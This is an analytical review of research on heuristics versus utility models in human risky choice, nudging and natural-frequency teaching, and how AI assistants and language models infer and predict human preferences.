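Brandstätter and colleagues, who invented the priority heuristic, replied that no single tool should explain every choice. In their *Postscript*, they say that people first look for a solution without conflict, and turn to a rule such as the priority heuristic only if there is none. There is no conflict, for instance, when one gamble has a much larger prize and nearly the same probability of winning it. Brandstätter and colleagues add that researchers still have to specify which conditions trigger which heuristic, and call this "the task ahead".

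Until somebody does, the reply weakens the claim that the heuristics predict choices. When two heuristics disagree about which of two gambles a person will choose, a researcher who picks the heuristic after seeing the answer cannot be wrong. Brandstätter and colleagues object that this problem is worse for their rivals, because prospect theory allows countless combinations of parameter values, while they themselves consider only a handful of heuristics. But the number of heuristics or parameter values matters less than whether the rule for choosing among them is fixed in advance.

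Part of their reply does fix it, and Birnbaum tested that part. The $100 and $50 gambles each have a noticeable advantage, one in its larger prize and the other in its smaller one, so there is no solution without conflict. People should then fall back on the priority heuristic, but most did not. Birnbaum concludes that the toolbox idea in general cannot be refuted. That is fair as long as anyone may add another tool, but a toolbox whose contents and order of use are stated can be refuted like any other model.

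### Evidence from timing

Brandstätter and colleagues also found that 121 students took longer to decide when the priority heuristic required three reasons than when it required one. For gambles with two outcomes, the median times were 10.1 and 9.3 seconds. But Johnson (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that people often moved between an outcome and its probability, as they would if they were multiplying the two, and that the heuristic does not account for this.

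Brandstätter and colleagues answer that the usual measure is misleading. It divides the number of moves between an outcome and its probability by the number of moves between the same attribute of different gambles. Readers tend to take any ratio above 1 as evidence that people multiply outcomes by probabilities. But people who evaluate one gamble at a time should produce a ratio of 4, and people who compare gambles reason by reason should produce 0.5, so a group split evenly between the two would average 2.25. The correction is sound, but it shows only that the evidence is compatible with a mixture of strategies.

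A clearer comparison comes from the ultimatum game. Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin (2012), in *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game*, had 70 students in Zurich respond to 24 offers in the version with two given splits. The students fell into four groups:

- Thirty never rejected anything.
- Six followed the short tree, which compares the offer first with the proposer's share and then with the other split.
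- Twenty-one added a last question: would I have made the same offer?
- Thirteen seemed to rely mainly on that last question.

The trees reproduced 100%, 95%, 88% and 67% of the four groups' decisions. These are measures of fit, because Hertwig and colleagues designed the trees after seeing the decisions.

The researchers did not use the response times to design the trees, so the times are a better test. The trees imply that the same person takes longer to decide on offers that need more questions, while Fehr and Schmidt's formula, read as a description of thinking, requires the same calculation for every offer. The six responders with the short tree took 3.5 seconds on average when the first question was enough to decide, and about 5 seconds when they also needed the second. In the group of twenty-one, the second question added only 0.2 seconds, which could be chance, but decisions that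 reached the last question took 6.1 seconds, against 4.7 for those that ended one question earlier.

This favours the trees, with two reservations. Fehr and Schmidt's model is an as-if model, so its defenders can say that it makes no predictions about how long decisions take. The offers that need more questions are also the ones where money and fairness conflict, and people may hesitate over a close decision whatever method they use.

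### Testing the other side's models

Katsikopoulos wrote in 2014 that he knew of no idealistic study that tested pragmatic models. But Birnbaum, who defends the TAX model, had published tests of the priority heuristic six years earlier. TAX counts as idealistic because it keeps the weighting and adding of expected utility, and the priority heuristic's inventors had grouped TAX with prospect theory. Excluding Birnbaum because he is a psychologist would also exclude Kahneman and Tversky. Hilbig and Fiedler are not counterexamples, since they tested the heuristic without defending a utility model of their own. Katsikopoulos's remark may still describe a habit among economists, but that habit has since weakened. In 2023, *Heuristics Unveiled*, by the economists Georgalos and Nabil, compared toolbox models with prospect theory.

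The pragmatists' own standard, set out in Brighton and Gigerenzer's *Towards Competitive Instead of Biased Testing of Heuristics* (2011), has three minimum criteria: tests should compare competing models, examine individuals, and check whether people select heuristics to suit the task. The 2006 contest met only the first. It scored models on how well they predicted the majority choice in each problem, and a rule can predict every majority choice even if few individuals follow it throughout.

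### Ten thousand choice problems

Influential studies of risky choice used a few dozen problems. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices on 9,831 problems. They let a neural network, a flexible function with very many free parameters, learn the best formula for utility from the data instead of proposing one themselves. They trained each model on about 9,000 problems, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different divisions of the data.

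They began with expected utility and removed its assumptions one at a time. A model's accuracy is the share of problems in which it correctly predicted the gamble that most people preferred.

| Model | What it allows | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned expected utility | Any utility function | 81.41% |
| Learned prospect theory | Also any weighting of probabilities | 82.33% |
| Unconstrained network | Any use of all the information about both gambles | 84.81% |
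| Mixture of theories | Two utility and two weighting functions, combined to suit the problem | 84.15% |

The best and worst of these differ by about 34 problems in a thousand. Most of the improvement came from dropping the assumption that people value each gamble separately. Expected utility and prospect theory make this assumption, but the priority heuristic does not, so the heuristics culture was right on this point. However, Peterson and colleagues found that the best models still largely multiply outcomes by probabilities and add up the results, as the optimization culture proposes and the priority heuristic does not.

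The mixture also resembles a toolbox. A network sets how much weight each function gets for a pair of gambles, based mainly on the largest and smallest outcomes and how widely the outcomes vary. In 2008 Brandstätter and colleagues challenged supporters of a single formula to specify which parameter values people use in which situations. The mixture meets that challenge, and its switching rule was fixed before the test, unlike in the reply to Birnbaum.

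None of 21 other well-known theories beat prospect theory on these data. The main measure of error put simple heuristics at a disadvantage because it used the percentage of people choosing each gamble. If 80% of people choose the gamble a heuristic picks, the heuristic is penalized for in effect predicting 100%, while a model that predicts 80% is not penalized. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. When there were only as many problems as in earlier experiments, the theories researchers had written by hand predicted better than the learned ones. BEAST, a process model that combines expected value with several kinds of mental simulation, was the best of the hand-written theories at that scale.

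BEAST predicted even better when combined with machine learning. In *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning*, Plonsky and colleagues (2025) gave a learning algorithm BEAST's predictions and the psychological quantities behind the model. The combination won an open competition to predict risky choices. It also predicted better than neural networks trained on large data sets and than dozens of behavioural models. Even with thousands of problems, a theory about how people decide improved the predictions.

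*Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for strategic choices. The researchers collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and a neural network predicted the decisions better than the leading theories did. They then built a simpler model to find out what the network had learned. People's ability to choose the best response, and to reason about the other player, varied with the complexity of the game. A parameter that an economist would estimate once for each person therefore has to change from game to game.

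Centaur goes furthest in this direction. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model with 70 billion parameters on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than specialized cognitive models did, and its predictions remained accurate after some changes to the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025) questioned whether it understands those tasks. When they replaced the instructions with one to always choose the option labelled J, Centaur still predicted many of the original participants' choices, although anyone who had read the new instructions would have chosen J.

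These models have very many free parameters and are strictly tested out of sample. They don't fit Katsikopoulos's table, which pairs free parameters with explanation and fixed ones with prediction. They most resemble the work of Breiman's algorithmic modelers, on whom Katsikopoulos partly based his pragmatists. The pragmatists fixed their parameters because that was a good way to avoid overfitting with a few dozen problems. Someone who cares only about prediction has much less reason to fix them when there are ten thousand problems.

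## Advising people and designing machines that decide

Each of Katsikopoulos's two stories about human rationality implies a way to help people decide. In one, people err systematically, so others can nudge them by changing how the options appear without forbidding any or making them much more expensive. For example, an employer might enrol all staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. The other, pragmatic story suggests teaching people which tool to use when.

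Katsikopoulos thinks the stories also affect the public differently. As Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues summarize his argument, the idealistic story frustrates people and leads them to leave their choices to supposed experts, while the pragmatic story makes them feel empowered. The paper offers no data for this claim, though it would be easy to test. A researcher could give each account of human judgment to a different group of patients and count how many in each group then want a doctor to decide for them.

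### Nudging and teaching

Suppose 1% of the women at a screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 90% of the women with cancer and for 9% of those without. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 9%

Gigerenzer's group teaches people to turn such percentages into natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, or about 1 in 11. The arithmetic is easier because the counts already reflect how rare the disease is.

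Gigerenzer gave 160 gynaecologists this problem with four possible answers, and only 21% chose the right one. After a training session on natural frequencies, 87% did. Results are usually less impressive. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that on average 24% of people solve such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. Most of these experiments changed only the wording of the problem, which a clinic could do in a leaflet without teaching anybody, so only part of the evidence for natural frequencies supports education.

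The evidence for nudging has weakened. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of messages that try to improve people's health habits by telling them how others behave. The average effect was small but positive. However, small studies with large positive effects were overrepresented, which suggests that studies finding no effect often go unpublished. No effect remained after a correction for this.

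*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that nudges in general, not just norm messages, may work much less well than their advocates thought, while *Nudging to increase the uptake of cancer screening* finds generally positive, though varied, effects. In 2022, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of unpublished studies by obtaining the full records of two American nudge units, with 126 trials. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people who took the desired action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. The smaller effect may still be worthwhile for a letter that costs almost nothing.

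None of this shows which approach is better. The nudge studies measure what people do, while the mammography studies measure whether people calculate correctly, and a woman who understands her result may not end up healthier. The economist Wade Hands raised a similar doubt about the pragmatic programme in the special issue that carried Katsikopoulos's paper. Hands considered four kinds of evidence that could justify a standard of rationality:

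- People adopt it in practice.
- They say they would adopt it.
- They lose out if they violate it.
- They are able to follow it.

He found little evidence of the first three kinds for fast-and-frugal heuristics. In particular, nobody had shown that people who use them are better off over time. Their only apparent advantage over the standard theory was that they were easier to follow, and he thought even that evidence was weak.

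Nathan Berg, an economist who has worked on the heuristics programme, disagrees. He thinks that we should judge a way of deciding by the payoffs it earns where people use it, and that nobody has shown that people with consistent preferences live better. This is a fair objection to treating the axioms as the standard, but it doesn't supply the evidence Hands asked for.

### When simple rules match optimized models

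A rule's performance is easier to measure when the right answer is on record. In *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, Katsikopoulos reports a comparison, published with three colleagues in 2020, on 64 classification tasks. The data sets had between 95 and 32,561 cases, with a median of 904. The median number of cues per case was 19.

The optimized model was CART (classification and regression trees), which Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984. The algorithm searches the data for the question that best separates the classes, divides the cases by their answers, and repeats the search within each part. CART was compared with two heuristics. Tallying counts the cues in favour of a class and weights them equally, while a fast-and-frugal tree is one in which every question can lead directly to a decision. Each heuristic was only about half a percentage point less accurate than CART. The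 heuristics did better than CART on hard tasks but worse on easy ones, where errors were rare.

Katsikopoulos's explanation is sparsity. A model is sparse if only a small proportion of its parameters differ from zero, which leaves it less room to overfit. Statisticians divide a model's error on new cases into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, because the model has the wrong form. Variance is how much the model's predictions change from one sample to another. A sparse model usually has more bias and less variance, so it should do relatively well when data are scarce or noisy, which is consistent with the heuristics' advantage on the harder tasks.

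Sometimes a simple rule adds no bias. Suppose a linear model gives three yes-or-no cues the weights 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours option A and the other two favour B, A still wins by 4 to 3. A person can therefore check the cues in order of weight, decide by the first one on which the options differ, and always agree with the linear model. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, this no longer works, because B would win by 5 to 4. In *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) describe this condition and two others under which the rule matches a linear model. They cite Özgür Şimşek's study of 51 real data sets, which found that such conditions are common. In the median data set, the rule did as well as linear regression in about 90% of cases.

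The 64-task comparison has limits. CART builds a single tree, and later methods such as random forests, which combine hundreds of trees to reduce variance, are usually more accurate. Katsikopoulos says that heuristics come close to these methods too, but he gives no figures. An error rate also counts all mistakes equally, whereas a hospital would consider some worse than others. Finally, researchers can also find sparse models by optimization, as he acknowledges, so the result is better evidence for simple models than for satisficing.

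His other main example has too little data for CART. Between 2004 and 2009, NATO soldiers at checkpoints in Afghanistan had to judge whether approaching cars carried suicide attackers. Niklas Keller and Katsikopoulos examined leaked reports of seven suicide attacks and 1,053 incidents with civilians, in which 204 people were killed or injured. In 1,020 of the civilian incidents, soldiers seem to have relied almost entirely on whether the driver complied with instructions, such as by slowing down. Standard methods fail because soldiers recognized none of the seven attackers, so the estimated chance of recognizing one is zero.

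Keller and Katsikopoulos asked military experts for further cues instead. They combined these with compliance in a fast-and-frugal tree, where one question is whether anything else, such as an intelligence report, makes the car suspicious. They calculated that using the tree would have reduced casualties in the recorded incidents by 62%, from 204 to 78.

This calculation assumes that the reports describe the cues correctly and that soldiers could have noticed them in time. The number of civilian casualties is not enough to judge the tree, because soldiers who treated every car as friendly would have shot no civilians. We also need to know how many attackers would get through. Seven attacks are too few to estimate that, and attackers who learned which cues the soldiers used could change their behaviour.

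Katsikopoulos also praises a tallying rule by the historian Allan Lichtman for predicting US presidential elections. The rule has 13 statements, such as that the economy is not in recession, and predicts that the challenger will win if six or more are false. Lichtman counted six false statements in September 2016 and predicted Donald Trump's victory. Katsikopoulos's article, accepted in June 2024, credits the rule with a perfect record since 1984. That September, Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost. Even before then, the record was weak evidence for the rule, because it covered only ten elections and some statements require judgment, such as whether a candidate is charismatic.

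### Artificial agents that decide

Katsikopoulos takes his "unified view" of human and artificial decision making from Simon, who saw people and computers as systems that process information. On this view, the same models can describe both. Katsikopoulos objects that computer scientists now equate smart computation with complex statistics and optimization. He thinks a machine can often decide well with fast-and-frugal heuristics, and that people can then understand how it decided. Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2025), in *Fast-and-frugal heuristics*, make a similar case to managers and call such rules "analytical models of intuition".

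*Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) applies some of these ideas to a simulated household assistant that must interpret vague commands. In one example, the agent has just put a book on the table when it hears only "Could you switch on …". Logical rules leave three possibilities: a lamp, a television and a microwave. The agent scores each on how well it fits the previous action, how recently it came up, and how well it matches this user's habits. The weighted totals are 0.42 for the lamp, 0.24 for the television and 0.19 for the microwave. The lamp's total is 75% higher than the television's, above the required 25%, so the agent switches on the lamp. If the lead had been under 25%, it would have asked the user.

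The test used 3,000 ambiguous commands in a household with 66 objects, based on the routines of five people. When the agent had to act without asking, it chose the right object 62.7% of the time. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, given the same history of each user, was right 30.9% of the time, or 35.9% if the logical rules first removed impossible objects. When they could ask questions, the agent did so in 26.6% of cases and GPT-5.1 in about 46%. Most of the agent's advantage came from information about the particular user. With another person's history, its accuracy fell to 16.0%, below the 26.4% it reached without any information about habits.

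OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.1, so the gap is weak evidence about current language models. Each simulated user also had consistent habits, which favours a method that looks for habits. The agent is not especially frugal either, since it uses 3,983 attributes of objects and 2,508 combinations of them, and adds up three scores with weights estimated from data. The results are stronger evidence for organizing knowledge about a user well than for using little of it.

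### Machines that infer what people want

An assistant that learns what someone wants from their choices needs a model of how that person chooses. Researchers call this problem reward inference or inverse reinforcement learning. The usual model is an idealist's optimizer with random errors, in which the probability of choosing option j is

exp(Uⱼ/s) / Σ exp(Uₖ/s)

where U is the option's utility to the person, s is the size of the errors, and the sum runs over all the options. The person usually picks the best option, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.

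Suppose a machine applies this model to the choices of someone who refuses any bet on which they could lose more than €5 and accepts all others. The machine initially assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, that losses count 2.25 times as much as gains or that they count 20 times as much. It sets s at €10 and assigns a utility of zero to refusing a bet. The person refuses an even chance of winning €100 or losing €6, then accepts an even chance of winning €50 or losing €5.

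| Assumption about the person | Probability of refusing the first bet | Probability of accepting the second bet |
|---|---|---|
| Losses count 2.25 times as much | 1.3% | 87% |
| Losses count 20 times as much | 73% | 8% |
| Never risks more than €5 | 100% | 100% |

After the first refusal, the machine assigns a 98% probability to the view that losses count 20 times as much. If it were betting on the person's behalf, it would turn down the €50 bet, even though the person wants it. After the person accepts that bet, the machine still assigns this view 83%, because it treats the acceptance as a mistake. If the machine had included the simple rule as a third possibility, equally likely at first, it would now assign the rule 94%.

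*Human irrationality* (2021) reports the same problem in simulations. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they have not noticed a better one further away. A machine that assumes near-optimal choice infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to them as the better one. Wrongly assuming that people choose near-optimally harmed inference far more than their irrationality did. When the machine knew how the person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes helped inference. In the betting example, a machine that knew the form of the rule would learn from the two choices that the person's limit is at least €5 and below €6.

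Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small errors in a model of how a person chooses can, in the worst case, produce arbitrarily large errors in inferences about what the person wants. They also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the inference error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Under those assumptions, better models of human choice should lead to better inferences, whether the models come from the optimization or the heuristics culture. A designer could include heuristics among the candidate models, or assume that people use the best rule their limited cognitive resources allow, as in resource-rational analysis.

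People's rules may also change while the machine is observing their choices. Someone new to a city will try restaurants they turn out to dislike, and those visits are poor evidence of their taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming that a person's way of choosing stays fixed.

### How language models predict people

Language models have no explicit formula for human choice, but their predictions can reveal a similar assumption. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict people's choices in the 9,831 gambling problems that Peterson and colleagues had used. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value. For people's real choices, the correlation was only 0.48.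 When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o came closer to what humans had chosen.

Liu and colleagues also tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models ranked 47 choices between bundles of sweets by how strongly each suggested that someone liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings, because people also tend to assume others are rational when interpreting their choices. Users may therefore find a model's account of somebody's preferences convincing even when it is wrong.

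These models date from 2024, but other researchers have found the same error in a game. Each player picks a number, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds. Players who all reasoned perfectly would choose 0. But if real players average 36, the winning number is 24, and someone who picks 5 because it is close to the logical answer loses. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) compares language models with human players in this game. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they overestimated how logically their opponents would play.

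Newer studies mostly examine the models' own choices, with mixed results. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless told otherwise. But *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) reports that language models overweight small probabilities in described lotteries, as people do. Bini and Jin (2026) find that more advanced models give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and often rational ones in tasks about beliefs. These studies neither confirm nor overturn the finding about predictions, because a model that chooses like a person doesn't necessarily predict people well. Networks trained directly on people's choices predict those choices much better.

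Even when a language model makes human-like choices, it may reach them by a different process than people do. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Like people, all of them picked the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a treat or in similar terms. According to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, such a context makes people care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and context showed both changes. A shopping assistant built on such a model might therefore correctly predict that someone will pay extra for a birthday present, but misjudge how much.
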